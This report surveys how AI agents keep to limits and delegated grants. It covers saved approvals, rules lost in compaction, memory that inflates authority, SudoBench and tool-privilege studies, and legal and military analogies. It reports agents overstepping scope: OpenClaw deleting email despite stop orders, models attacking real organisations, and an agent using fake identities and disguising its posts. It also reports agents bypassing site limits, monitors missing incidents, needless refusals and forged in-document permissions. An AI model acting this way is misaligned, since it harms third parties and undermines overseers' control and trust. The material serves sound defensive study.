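Programming agents keep some approvals long after the task that prompted them. If a user of Claude Code approves a shell command and chooses not to be asked again, the program saves a rule for all future sessions in the same repository, according to Anthropic. Approval to edit files lasts only until the session ends. Codex stores an allowed command in the user's settings so that future runs can skip the prompt, according to OpenAI's *Rules*. In the code editor VS Code, users can choose whether an approval lasts for the session, the project or all future sessions, according to Microsoft's *Explore Agentic Development*.

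A short-lived approval can still be broad. The command-line version of Copilot, GitHub's programming agent, clears a session's approvals when the session ends. But a user who approves deleting one file for the rest of the session approves every use of the delete command during that time. GitHub provides a command that revokes everything the user has allowed so far.

Saved approvals are becoming more common. Anthropic found that the share of active command-line users with their own rule allowing shell commands was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. By June 2026, 62% of users had either chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command or used the mode that skips prompts. These figures count users, so they don't show how many rules a typical user has or how many are still useful. Auto mode ignores saved rules that would let the agent run any code, but those rules take effect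 again when the user leaves auto mode.

*When Consent Outlives Context* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) found that approvals kept across tasks and sessions make attacks on agents more likely to succeed.

Saved approvals cannot cancel a prohibition that the program enforces. In Claude Code, a matching deny rule takes effect no matter how many allow rules also match, and Codex applies the most restrictive matching rule. In the notation used for the ceiling, additional approvals enlarge G but leave L unchanged. A limit that exists only in the conversation lacks this protection.

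### Limits lost in summaries

A language model can read only a limited amount of text at once. When a conversation approaches that limit, the harness compacts it, usually by having a model write a summary to replace the older messages. The summary is meant to keep the task going, so it tends to include file names and next steps but may leave out a rule that hasn't come up recently.

In *Governance Decay*, Chen (2026) tested seven models on nine tasks. In each task, the agent read a rule, such as a ban on purchases above $100, worked through unrelated material and then received a request that would break the rule. When agents could see the full conversation, none broke the rule. After one compaction, they broke it in 30% of runs, compared with 47% of runs in which they were never given the rule.

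Several checks suggest that agents broke the rule because it was missing from the summary. Three models examined 81 of the compacted conversations and voted on whether the rule had survived. Agents never broke it in the 18 where it had survived, and broke it in 40% of the other 63. When Chen removed the rule from a summary by hand, the model GLM-5.1 broke it 60% of the time, and when Chen put it back, GLM-5.1 always obeyed. GLM-5.1 broke rules in 7% of runs when it used its own summaries and in 53% when it used summaries by another model, DeepSeek-V4.

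Compaction increased violations most for rules specific to one organisation, by 50 percentage points, compared with 6 for general safety norms such as not revealing a customer's social security number. Training makes models somewhat reluctant to hand over personal data even without a rule, but it doesn't teach them the maintenance company's $200 limit. A rule like that is therefore the most likely to be lost without the agent noticing.

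Chen used tight summaries to provoke the problem. When the summary could run to 300 words, 88% of rules survived and agents broke 7%. At 15 words, 23% survived and agents broke 28%. Long tasks are riskier still because the harness compacts them repeatedly, and violations rose to 78% after four rounds. The problem also appeared with the official summariser of LangMem, an existing memory library for agents, where violations reached 95% for DeepSeek-V4 and 70% for GLM-5.1 in 20 runs each.

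Compaction caused no violations when the company put the rule in the system message, the opening instructions that the harness keeps in full, but many when the rule came from a user's message, a stored memory or a tool's output. Claude Code similarly reloads most of its startup material after a compaction but replaces the conversation with a summary, according to Anthropic. Anthropic's *Configure auto mode* warns that a boundary stated in conversation, such as "don't push until I review", can be lost this way, and recommends a rule that forces a prompt or blocks the command.

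Chen's remedy is to copy the rules back into the context word for word after every compaction. This took about 47 tokens (short pieces of text) and brought violations back to zero. In a separate test, agents with the copied rules still completed 99% of permitted actions.

### The OpenClaw email deletions

In February 2026, an AI agent lost an instruction and also had authority that its task didn't require. Summer Yue, the director of alignment at Meta, had asked the agent, OpenClaw, to suggest which emails to archive or delete. In a post that Willison (2026) reproduces, Yue recalls adding "don't action until I tell you to". The request had worked on a small test inbox, but the real inbox was so large that it triggered compaction, and Yue reports that the agent lost the instruction in the process.

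The agent began deleting old emails in bulk. Yue's screenshot shows a message at 6:00 p.m. asking what it was doing and three orders to stop in the next three minutes, while the agent carried on. Yue could not stop it from a phone and had to run to the computer.

Accounts of the damage differ. OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026) reports that hundreds of emails were deleted, while AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026) records an attempt to delete them and attributes the account to Yue. The compaction explanation also comes from Yue and may be incomplete. When another user suggested that instructions to be proactive had caused the deletions, Yue replied that they had removed every such instruction they could find beforehand but might have missed something, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys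 to her emails*. Compaction also doesn't readily explain why the agent ignored orders to stop, because Yue sent them after the deletions had started.

The case still illustrates how the two problems combine. Suggesting which emails to delete requires only permission to read them. If the agent's credential had allowed only reading, the agent could not have deleted any emails, even after losing the instruction.

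### Remarks that turn into permissions

Summaries can also add authority. Suppose the maintenance agent suggests that it could restart the test server without asking, and the engineer doesn't reply. If the agent then writes "restarts don't need approval" in its notes, it can't tell from them in a later session that nobody agreed.

Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Memory Becomes Authority*, tested for this mistake with 350 pairs of conversations. In one conversation of each pair, the user states a fact, preference, rule or decision. In the other, the same statement comes from a source such as a tool's output or the agent's own suggestion, and the user never adopts it. A model then turns each conversation into stored memories.

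The test paired each of seven models with each of seven sets of instructions for writing memories. In 48 of the 49 combinations, the model stored some of the unadopted statements as if they had the user's authority. The remaining combination avoided this mistake only because it stored none of the statements. On average, models stored 17.8% of the statements with too much authority, stored 8.2% with their status unchanged and left out the other 74%.

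When a memory is stored without its source, the agent that reads it can't recover the source. Models that received such memories took the action in 50.3% of cases where the user had not authorised it and in 49.4% of cases where the user had. Describing the source in words lowered the rate of unauthorised action only to 40.5%. Adding a separate label that specified what the memory could authorise lowered it to 2.7%.

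Zhan and colleagues then had a model assign the labels automatically. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 to none, and completed legitimate tasks rose from 139 to 140. The result is encouraging for a simple measure, but the labels depend on the harness tracking who wrote each message. They also can't restore information that a memory leaves out, which is one reason 60% of the legitimate tasks still failed.

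### What a record of grants must contain

Even a summary that lists everyone's current permissions correctly can be inadequate. Suppose the company lets the engineer read a log, and the engineer passes this permission to the maintenance agent. In a second version, the company has also given the agent permission directly. The engineer and the agent can read the log in both versions, but if the company withdraws the engineer's permission, the agent loses access only in the first. *ResidualAuth* (Choi, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) studies what a system has to remember to handle such cases correctly.

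The same current permissions can hide many histories. Suppose the company authorises the engineer, the engineer authorises the agent, and the agent authorises a sub-agent. Three more grants could exist without changing who has access: from the company to the agent, from the company to the sub-agent, and from the engineer to the sub-agent. Any combination is possible, so there are 2³ = 8 histories, and for any two of them some series of withdrawals would lead to different results. With N people and agents below the company, Choi and colleagues prove that at least

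2^(N(N−1)/2)

histories can look identical in this way. Storage is not the obstacle. For ten people and agents, a system can note whether each of the 100 possible direct grants exists, which takes 100 bits for each type of permission. But the record has to show who granted what to whom, and a summary of current access omits this.

Choi and colleagues built pairs of cases like the two versions of the log and asked models whether an action was still allowed after a withdrawal. GPT-5.6 answered both cases correctly in 30 of 32 pairs when given the full history, but in none when given a 256-token summary. The two summaries in each pair were identical, so no model could have answered both cases correctly.

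Models also had trouble keeping the record themselves. Qwen3.6 and Gemma 4 updated a short memory after every eight events and then answered questions about 96 pairs:

| Source of information | Qwen3.6, pairs correct | Gemma 4, pairs correct |
|---|---|---|
| Memory kept by the model | 57 | 61 |
| Full history | 90 | 86 |
| Exact record of grants | 94 | 88 |

The exact record always fitted within the memory's size limit, so the models had room to keep what they lost. Part of the gap may come from the prompts, which described the exact records as complete and warned that the memories might have omissions.

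In another test, Qwen3.6 made eight unauthorised attempts in each of two runs, one without an outside check and one with it. All eight took effect without the check, and none did with it. Qwen3.6's judgment was equally poor in both runs, since it got no pair completely right in either.

### Keeping limits and grants outside the model

The maintenance company should therefore keep its limits and grants in a record that the agent can read but not freely rewrite, as PORTICO does for temporary permissions. A monitor checks every protected action against this record. After each compaction, the harness copies the current limits from the record into the agent's context so that the agent doesn't plan steps the monitor will refuse. This copy is also the main safeguard for rules that a monitor can't reliably check, such as the ban on sending out customer data in paraphrased form.

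Each entry needs the details that Wei and Xiong list for a grant, plus the earlier grant it depends on. The harness can then remove all of a ticket's approvals when the ticket closes, including any that a user saved with "don't ask again". *Always-On Agents* adds that a deletion must reach whatever the system has derived from the deleted item. Otherwise, an old summary could restore a permission the engineer has withdrawn.

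Instructions like Yue's are harder to handle because they arrive in the middle of a conversation, and something has to turn them into entries. The harness could let the model add restrictions by itself but require the engineer to confirm before it removes a restriction or adds a permission. A misreading would then block some work without giving the agent any new authority. The model might still fail to recognise a sentence as a restriction, so actions such as deleting and paying should need approval by default.

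An outside record can also be wrong. Choi and colleagues point out that information moved out of the model still needs to be maintained, and they haven't tested what happens when the record is out of date. If the company withdraws the engineer's permission but doesn't update the record until the next morning, the monitor will let the agent keep reading the log all night.

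## How well models keep to limits and grants

An accurate record of limits and grants helps only if the agent acts on it. The maintenance agent might open a customer's file without permission, or refuse to open one even though the engineer's ticket plainly allows it. Some common defences reduce unauthorised actions but not unwarranted refusals.

### Pairs of requests that differ in one field

AuthBench tested whether models could work out which permissions a task needs. *SUDOBENCH* (Siu, Shi and colleagues, 2026) gave models the permissions and tested whether they kept to them. The benchmark has 135 pairs of cases, set in a fictional consulting firm. Both cases in a pair have the same request, documents and files, and differ only in one piece of information from the harness. The agent should carry out the request in one case and refuse it in the other. A model passes a pair only if it gets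 both cases right, so a model that always refuses scores zero.

In one pair, a user asks the agent to read a memo and complete its action items, which include sending a client's contact list to a member of staff. The agent should send the list in the version where the harness labels the memo as written by a verified colleague, but not in the version where the harness labels it as written by an outsider whose identity the firm couldn't verify.

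A third of the pairs vary a document's author in this way, and another third vary the user's permissions. In the rest, a document from a verified colleague contains a request for an action that the session's permissions may or may not allow. This last third tests whether a model treats a trusted source as sufficient authorisation.

Siu and colleagues ran the tests on ten leading models in April and May 2026, with different amounts of information. They also calculated what would have happened if the harness had blocked every unauthorised call. The results are percentages of 1,350 pairs:

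| Information the model received | Both cases right | Acted in both | Acted in neither | Acted only in the forbidden case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.8 | 55.2 | 34.4 | 4.7 |
| Author of each document | 20.1 | 43.0 | 34.3 | 2.5 |
| List of permissions | 45.9 | 15.1 | 37.4 | 1.6 |
| Both | 49.3 | 13.6 | 36.2 | 0.9 |
| Both, with unauthorised calls blocked | 62.9 | 0 | 37.1 | 0 |

Without information about authorisation, the model cannot distinguish the two cases, so the 5.8% reflects chance. Agents in real use often lack this information. Siu and colleagues examined the code of OpenClaw and three related programs and found that none gave the model a list of the user's permissions or a stable identifier for the user.

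Blocking turns every pair in which the model acted in both cases into a pass, which raises the score from 49.3% to 62.9%. It can't help with the other 37.1%, in which the model failed to carry out an authorised request, because a check can only stop actions.

Giving models more information raised their refusals of unauthorised requests from 40% with none of it to 86% with all of it, but they failed 37 to 39% of authorised requests in every condition. When a failed run included a reason, the most common one was that the data were sensitive. In an audit of 500 such failures, the model gave this reason in 22%, without citing any rule about who could see the data. In another 12%, it claimed that some authorisation was missing, though nothing in the harness said so. When models had the permission list as well as the author labels, refusals over sensitivity made up a smaller share of the failures,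 but claims of missing authorisation rose from 4% to 15%, as models misread the list.

The failure rate overstates how often models deliberately refuse. With full information, 15% of the failures on authorised requests came from runs that reached the five-turn limit, and some of those runs reached it after a file request that the test software didn't support. Excluding all runs that reached the limit, models completed 66.7% of authorised requests. The benchmark also assumes that a verified colleague may give the agent work. In a firm where only the user may do so, some of the refusals counted as failures would be correct.

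The models differed mainly in which mistake they made. Grok 4.20 completed 79% of authorised requests but refused only 32% of unauthorised ones. GPT-5.4 and three other models refused at least 98% of unauthorised requests but completed only 33 to 61% of authorised ones. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, handling both the authorised and the unauthorised request correctly in 64.4% of pairs. Newer models may do better, but a company can't infer this from a low rate of forbidden actions, since GPT-5.4 already had a low rate and still failed to complete many authorised requests.

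Siu and colleagues also put false labels and permissions inside documents, after instructing the models to ignore any that appeared there. Models followed the false information in 25 of 300 runs. Six of the ten models never did, but DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 false permissions. A permission list that exists only as text in the model's context can therefore still be forged.

### Needlessly powerful tools

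An agent can stay within its permissions and still use more authority than a task needs. *When Lower Privileges Suffice* (Yang, Bu and colleagues, 2026) tests this on 544 scenarios. Each offers six tools that can all complete the task, but three have much broader powers than the others. For example, an agent that has to change one employee's manager can use the normal personnel form or write directly to the employee database, which skips the usual checks. The ordinary tools return temporary errors unrelated to permissions, such as a lost connection. The main measure is how often a model uses a powerful tool before it has tried all the ordinary ones.

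Six of the eleven models did this in more than 30% of scenarios. Qwen3-8B, a small open model, did so in 64.9%, while Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.2 and GLM-5 stayed below 10%. Tool failures made the problem worse. GPT-5.2 chose a powerful tool at the start in only 5 scenarios, but in 13 after one ordinary tool had failed and in 35 after two had failed.

General safety training didn't solve the problem of models using needlessly powerful tools. Yang and colleagues trained two small models with an existing method for refusing harmful requests. The score of one, Qwen2.5-7B, on a test of harmful behaviour fell from 41.9% to 6.7%, but its needless use of powerful tools rose from 50.4% to 60.7%. Refusing harmful requests and avoiding needlessly powerful tools on legitimate ones appear to be separate skills.

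Elastic least privilege, the proposal to charge agents for access, depends on planners responding to the price of each permission. Parkinson, Vallati and colleagues (2026), in *Does Showing Agents the Privilege of Their Tools Reduce Over-Privileged Tool Selection?*, tested a simpler version with no budget. They added a label to each tool, such as "administer, cost 9/10", and ran the same 544 scenarios on eight models. They also tried an instruction to prefer the least powerful tool and to retry after an error. These are the results for Qwen3.5-397B, which improved the most:

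| What the model received | Used a powerful tool too early | Finished without any powerful tool |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 38.4% | 18.8% |
| Labels | 19.1% | 21.5% |
| Instruction | 9.9% | 39.5% |
| Both | 2.9% | 51.1% |

Labels halved the early use of powerful tools but barely changed how often the model avoided them altogether. In one scenario, the model had to publish an article. With labels alone, it tried each ordinary tool once, got three errors and then used a powerful tool. With labels and the instruction, it retried the first tool, which worked. The benchmark's main measure counts only the early use of powerful tools, so it overstates how effective labels were.

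Caution had a drawback here too. Claude Sonnet 4.6 rarely used a powerful tool, but when it had neither the labels nor the instruction, it finished only 19.9% of the tasks. It usually tried each of the three ordinary tools once, then stopped and reported the errors. Stopping to report would often be reasonable for the maintenance agent, although one retry would have completed the task.

The exact rates depend heavily on the test setup. Llama-3.1-8B used powerful tools too early in 55.9% of scenarios in the original study and in 12.9% in the follow-up.

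### Training a model to hold back

Developers can also train restraint directly. Yang and colleagues showed models examples of good tool choices, then rewarded them for finishing tasks with ordinary tools. This lowered Qwen3-8B's early use of powerful tools from 64.9% to 27.0%, with little effect on its general abilities.

Tu and Tu (2026), in *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents*, applied a similar idea to agents that run commands and use outside services. They score each action from 0 to 1 on six kinds of authority: changing data, running code, reaching outside the environment, reading secrets, affecting many things at once and leaving lasting changes. Let z be the highest scores a run reaches on the six scales and z* the scores that its task justifies. The excess authority is

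Δ = max(z − z*, 0),

calculated separately for each scale. If a task asks only for a suggested repair and the agent edits the file, its score for changing data exceeds what the task justifies. The reward falls as the excess grows. An attempt counts even if the software blocks it, so the model can't learn to rely on the block.

Tu and Tu trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with about four billion parameters, on 1,500 tasks and tested it on 500 others. After training, the model completed the task but used excess authority in 0.79% of runs, down from 4.56%. It completed the task without excess authority in 98.5% of runs, up from 64.4%, so it hadn't simply become less active.

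These figures come from the best of three training runs. On a smaller set of tasks, that run completed 97.6% without excess authority, while the other two completed about 86%. Tu and Tu designed both the training and test tasks. On Yang and colleagues' scenarios, training barely changed the rate of early use of powerful tools, which was 45.2% before and 45.0% after. After 400 further training tasks, half of them modelled on those scenarios, the rate fell to 38.0%, and to 26.7% when the prompt also asked for restraint.

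The model seems to have learned restraint mainly in situations like those it trained on. A supplier's training could therefore improve the maintenance agent's restraint with common tools but do little for the company's own tools. Tu and Tu present their method as an addition to permission checks and sandboxes, which are still needed to guarantee that an agent stays within its limits.

### The price of enforced restrictions

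Outside checks also get in the way of legitimate work. Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured this interference with Boundary-Bench, which adds restrictions to 89 existing command-line tasks. They tested 12 agents, each a model and its harness. Under the strictest settings, agents had no administrator rights, could write to only a few folders and could reach only an approved list of internet addresses. Nobody told them about the restrictions, so they discovered each one when an action failed.

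All 12 agents completed fewer tasks and cost more to run, but in different proportions:

| Model | Change in success rate | Change in cost per task |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | −7.1 points | +167% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | −18.0 points | +16% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | −18.3 points | +21% |

Grok 4.5 had the smallest drop in success but the largest increase in cost. With only three attempts per task, small differences between agents mean little, but these are large enough to affect which model a company should choose.

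Part of the loss was unavoidable because seven tasks required something that the restrictions prohibited. Without those seven, the agents lost between 2.4 and 13.5 points.

The agents rarely gave up. On the tasks that remained possible, average success fell from 72.5% to 65.1%. The share of runs that ran out of time rose from 12.0% to 16.4%, and the share with wrong solutions rose from 12.8% to 15.5%, but the share that stopped early rose only from 2.4% to 2.7%. Davidovich and colleagues also read the records of 200 restricted runs of GPT-5.6 Luna on two tasks where the typical cost had roughly tripled. Nearly all the extra cost came from workarounds, such as building a tool from source code because the agent couldn't download it.

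A company can estimate the effect of its restrictions before it deploys an agent. For 50 tasks, the benchmark's own solution still worked under the restrictions, and on those the agents' success fell by two points and their cost rose by 14%. Another 32 tasks were still possible, but not with that solution. On those, success fell by 16 points and cost rose to 2.6 times the original. The maintenance company could try a few past repairs under its planned restrictions to see which no longer work. It should also tell the agent what the restrictions are. Runs that hit a network block had 10.5 refused connections on average, and an agent that has been told it can't reach a site has less reason to keep trying. The study didn't test whether telling agents helps.

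The workarounds in these tests were harmless because the operating system enforced the restrictions. An equally persistent agent on an open network can do damage.

### What went wrong in 2026

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which Claude models broke into other organisations' systems. All four happened during hacking exercises in which a model had to find hidden text on a fictional target. In each case, the instructions did not specify which systems the model could attack. They said it had no internet access, which should have made such a limit unnecessary, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

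Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) had disclosed three of the incidents in July. Anthropic considered them closer to operational failures than to model failures at the time. It later reran parts of the tasks with altered evidence and concluded that the models had also interpreted evidence selectively and acted recklessly.

The reruns suggest that a clearer limit would have helped some models more than others. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that it was attacking a real company, but assumed the company was part of the exercise because it could reach the company's systems and the name matched the fictional target's. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead much less often. Claude Mythos 5 kept stating that it was in a simulation despite strong evidence that it wasn't. It continued its attack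 when Anthropic made the evidence clearer, and stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

Anthropic then built a simulated exercise that models could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, and the newer Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 in about 30%. The newer models did so only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated, so their rate in real systems could differ. Anthropic also searched about 481 million records of model activity and found no other case as serious as the four incidents.

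*Incident Report*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes a hacking exercise that the institute ran 122 times with seven models. AISI found 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations, in 10 of the runs. Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions, in nine of its 43 runs, and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other two, in one of its 35 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure the person reviewing it. The reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no evidence of real harm.

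AISI had deliberately left internet access open so that the agents could download tools. It hadn't told them to leave outsiders alone or avoid deceiving people, because this hadn't seemed necessary for models with alignment training. An explicit limit was missing here too. The scope was also unclear in some runs, where a faulty prompt led the agent to believe that it couldn't solve the exercise within the rules. But some agents overstepped even with correct prompts. In the most serious case, someone challenged the agent's posts and it edited them to look harmless, which is hard to attribute to a missing instruction.

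In both sets of exercises, the developers' filters against hacking were switched off and the agents' task was to break into something. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes cases that were less severe but may be more relevant to the maintenance agent. Claude got around a token or fee that restricted access to some data, and used link-shortening services to get past limits in its own web tool, even though these restrictions were in force.

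Claude also submitted a sensitive form on a real website and exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server. Instructions often leave such limits implicit, so the model has to infer them from the task. Anthropic says the cases it found had minimal real-world impact. It has since cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026).

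### Dividing the work between the model and outside checks

A clearer instruction would probably have prevented some of these actions, so the company should write its limits down even where they seem obvious. But it can't rely on wording alone when a mistake would be serious. AISI similarly concluded that good containment should work even if the model tests its boundaries.

A check outside the model should enforce any limit that software can look up. In two of SudoBench's three groups, deciding whether to block a call only requires checking a list of permissions. If the decision is left to the model, it will carry out about one unauthorised request in seven, even with full information.

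It is harder to check an action that is allowed only if the right person asked for it, because the harness would have to trace which document led the model to make the call. Few harnesses do this. With author labels, the models in SudoBench refused about 91% of requests from unverified authors, so the model's judgment is a useful second safeguard. But an attacker can send many documents and needs only one to succeed. Where the harness can't trace the source, the company should require approval for any action that would be hard to undo.

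The check should also not rely on the agent's own account of its actions. Anthropic tested whether its monitors would have caught the three incidents it studied in depth. A monitor that read the models' reasoning would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the reasoning led it to conclude that the environment was simulated. Auto mode's classifier, which doesn't read the agent's explanations, would have blocked two of the three, but its error rates in earlier tests show that it isn't fully reliable either.

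The company can label the permitted tools, tell the model to retry after an error, and let it choose among the tools. If the agent never needs a powerful tool, removing that tool is simpler and more reliable than asking the agent not to use it.

Only the model can carry out the authorised work, so the company should test for needless refusals as well as forbidden actions. It could write its own pairs of tickets, identical except for who issued them or what they permit. In daily use, the agent should report each refusal and the reason for it, so the engineer can correct a misreading or do the step personally. The engineer shouldn't widen the grant in response, because the agent already had the permission it declined to use.

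## Delegated authority in law, the military and government

Several of the limits that AI agents overstepped in 2026 were only implicit in their tasks. People who act for others also work from incomplete instructions, and courts, armed forces and legislatures have long had to decide what those instructions cover.

### What an instruction covers

Agency law deals with one person, the agent, acting for another, the principal. American courts often rely on the *Restatement (Third) of Agency* (2006), a summary of this law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and professors. Under the Restatement, an agent has actual authority to take an action if, when taking it, the agent reasonably believes that the principal wants it taken. That belief must be based on what the principal has said or done.

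Suppose the maintenance agent were a person. An error message that recommends deleting the damaged orders table would give them no authority to do so, because it doesn't come from the company. The order to "do whatever is needed" comes from someone the company has authorized to give instructions, but a person who has read the ban on deleting production data could not reasonably believe that the company wants the table deleted.

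Authority also extends to acts that are necessary or incidental to the principal's objectives, as the agent reasonably understands them. H2O, a platform for free law textbooks, gives the example of someone asked to repair a car's brakes. The owner needn't authorise each turn of the wrench, but hasn't authorised a laboratory to develop new braking technology. Ordering parts is less clear, but probably incidental to the repair.

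An agent's incidental acts can bind a principal to terms the principal never considered. The American Law Institute's *11th Circuit Court of Appeals Cites Restatement 3rd of Agency* (2018) reports a case in which homeowners' roofers ordered and opened packages of shingles with contract terms on the wrapping. The court held the homeowners to those terms because the roofers' authority to buy and install shingles included authority to accept the seller's terms. The maintenance agent is in a similar position when it installs a software package that comes with a licence.

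The rule on incidental acts settles most of the agent's small steps. A ticket for parser.py covers opening the file and making a backup copy. Editing config.py might be necessary, but an engineer who names two files probably meant to exclude the others, so a careful employee would ask before editing it. The rule is more useful as guidance for the model than as an access check, because a monitor can't compute what an employee would reasonably understand.

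Under the Restatement, an agent with a conflict of interest needs the principal's consent, which counts only if the agent has disclosed every material fact that it should know would affect the decision. The consent must also cover a specific act, or a type of act that the principal could expect in the ordinary course of the relationship. An approval prompt that shows only "python3 setup.py" would not meet this standard.

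### When authority ends

Actual authority ends when the parties have agreed it will, when either withdraws, or when circumstances change so much that the agent should conclude the principal would no longer agree. The passage of time can be such a change, so authority with no stated end lapses after a reasonable time, which depends on the task.

Suppose the tests were failing because of a fault at an outside supplier, and the supplier fixes it. The ticket has an hour left, but a sensible employee would see that nobody wants parser.py rewritten anymore. That employee also wouldn't act on an undated ticket found a year later. A harness can enforce the two-hour limit but will miss most such changes, so the company has to rely on the model to detect them and request confirmation.

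A principal's withdrawal of authority takes effect only when the agent has notice of it. This protects people who act in good faith before learning that their instructions have changed. Software doesn't need that protection, so the company's services should reject the agent's requests as soon as the engineer cancels the ticket, even if the agent has not yet received notice.

The law also protects outsiders who deal with an agent. An agent has apparent authority if an outsider reasonably believes that the principal has authorised the agent, and that belief is traceable to the principal's own words or conduct. H2O's *Apparent Authority* explains that actual authority depends on the agent's reasonable belief, while apparent authority depends on the outsider's. Apparent authority can therefore continue after actual authority ends, and it stops only when the outsider can no longer reasonably believe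 that the agent is authorised.

For example, the company may have paid for the agent's orders from the analysis service for months. If the engineer then tells only the agent to stop, the service could reasonably fill another $30 order. If the agent were a human employee, the company would probably have to pay, even though the employee had a duty to stay within their actual authority, so the company should tell the service too. *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (2025) proposes giving outsiders a chain of authority they can verify, so that they depend less on appearances.

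### Standing rules of engagement

Armed forces must settle many of these questions in advance, because a unit may be out of contact with its headquarters when it has to decide whether to fire. The US military's standing rules of engagement, issued in 2005, apply to operations outside US territory until someone rescinds them. They were still current when the army's *Operational Law Handbook 2020* appeared, and the Department of Defense (2023) has released a redacted copy.

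The standing rules are permissive. Commanders may use any lawful weapon or tactic to accomplish a mission, unless a supplemental measure restricts it or it needs approval from the Secretary of Defense or a combatant commander (an officer in charge of a major command). Separate rules reverse this default, mostly for operations inside the United States, where forces work among their own citizens. Under those rules, commanders need the secretary's permission to use any weapon or tactic the rules don't approve.

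Supplemental measures adapt the standing rules to one mission. According to the handbook, measures reserved for the president, the secretary or a combatant commander generally allow something otherwise restricted, while those left to lower commanders only add restrictions. Anyone who tightens rules that the secretary has approved must notify the secretary, which presumably helps senior officials notice when extra caution is making a mission impossible. The maintenance company could likewise record any restrictions engineers add to tickets.

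The released copy contains a sample message about a border conflict between two US allies, called Purple and Yellow. US forces must stay neutral, keep at least 50 nautical miles from both coasts and direct American merchant ships away from the area.

These measures do not remove a commander's right and duty to defend the unit against an attack or a demonstrated intent to attack. A ship on the Purple and Yellow mission could still return fire. Its commander may limit how individual sailors defend themselves, because the rules treat their self-defence as part of the unit's. The unit's response may be more intense than the attack, but its nature, duration and scope should not exceed what is needed.

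If W is what the law allows, M what the mission's rules allow and U what unit self-defence covers, a commander's effective authority is

W ∩ (M ∪ U).

The parts correspond roughly to those of the maintenance agent's rules:

| Military rule | Function | Counterpart for the maintenance agent |
|---|---|---|
| The law of armed conflict | Ceiling | Limits that no ticket can lift |
| The assigned mission and its rules | Grant | The engineer's ticket |
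| A senior official's permission for a restricted weapon or tactic | Exception by approval | A waiver from the head of data |
| Unit self-defence | Exception that is always available | Permission to stop and alert someone |

Unlike the exceptions discussed earlier, self-defence needs no approval at the time. Officers at any level may judge that an attack is imminent, and "imminent" need not mean immediate. According to the handbook, the line between self-defence and pursuing the mission is not always clear, and Corn's *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* calls for recalibrating the rules. Agency law has a narrower exception, agency of necessity, which *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes as authority that arises without the principal's consent.

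Giving an AI agent similar latitude would be risky, since some of the agents in the 2026 incidents misjudged whether their surroundings were real. The actions always available to the maintenance agent should therefore be harmless, such as stopping, preserving its log and alerting a person. Including them in every ticket would also prevent the case where the agent was allowed to restart a server but not to notify its owner.

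The standing rules also specify what to do while a conflict is unresolved. If a multinational force's rules appear inconsistent with the US right of self-defence, US forces refer the question up the chain of command and follow their own rules until they get an answer. The company's equivalent would be to keep the standing limit in force until someone entitled to change it replies.

### The 2001 authorisation to use force

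Congress passed the Authorization for Use of Military Force three days after the attacks of 11 September 2001. The text, reproduced in *Presidential References to the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force* (Weed, 2018), permits "all necessary and appropriate force" against the nations, organisations or persons that the president determines planned, authorised, committed or aided the attacks, or harboured those who did. Its purpose is to prevent future terrorism against the United States by the same groups.

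This grant of authority had one purpose, but that purpose has no end point, and the president both uses the authority and decides whom it covers. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor and former head of the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, told the U.S. House of Representatives (2021) that Congress acted before it fully knew who was responsible. It therefore described the enemy in general terms and set no limit of time or place.

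The government then broadened its use of the authorisation in steps. In 2004, it decided that al-Qaeda in Iraq was either part of al-Qaeda or an associated force. In a March 2009 brief, quoted in *Obama's AUMF Legacy*, it claimed the power to detain people who belonged to or substantially supported "associated forces". Al-Qaeda in Iraq later became the Islamic State and split from al-Qaeda. In 2016, the Obama administration argued that the split did not end the president's authority to fight a group the authorisation already covered.

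Each step seems to go only a little beyond the one before, but the last is far from the original text. The maintenance agent could drift in the same way, from parser.py to a file that uses it and then to that file's configuration. A fixed ceiling prevents this because every request is compared with the original ticket.

The Congressional Research Service (2013) found 30 publicly disclosed presidential references to the authorisation. The list, reprinted in the Congressional Record (2013), names ten countries where US forces operated: Afghanistan, the Philippines, Georgia, Yemen, Djibouti, Kenya, Ethiopia, Eritrea, Iraq and Somalia. A presidential report from December 2017, summarised by Weed, covers at least six others, including Syria, Libya and Niger.

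These counts include activities other than war, such as training and equipping local troops in Georgia. Weed also found that presidents relied mainly on their constitutional powers, and relied directly on the 2001 authorisation in only a few reports. However, the public record may omit some operations.

Many reports cite both sources of authority without making clear which one justified a particular operation. Tymshare's compiler had a similar problem. An AI agent's monitor can avoid this problem by justifying each action under a single grant.

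Critics argue that the executive went far beyond what Congress had agreed to. Dixon (2026), in *It's Time to Repeal the 2001 Authorization for Use of Military Force*, writes that successive administrations stretched the authorisation "beyond any reasonable interpretation". Responsible Statecraft (2024) cites a report that found that such unrestricted authorisations are unusual. Goldsmith (2026), in *The 25th Anniversary of the 2001 AUMF*, accepts that many members of Congress thought they were authorising force only against those with an actual connection to the attacks.

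Defenders reply that Congress knew about the wider war and supported it. The Obama administration pointed out that Congress had specifically funded the campaign against the Islamic State. *Congress's Intimate Involvement in Managing the Forever War* (2023) argues that critics who focus on authorisations misunderstand Congress's role, because authorisations are neither the only nor the main way it has engaged with the war.

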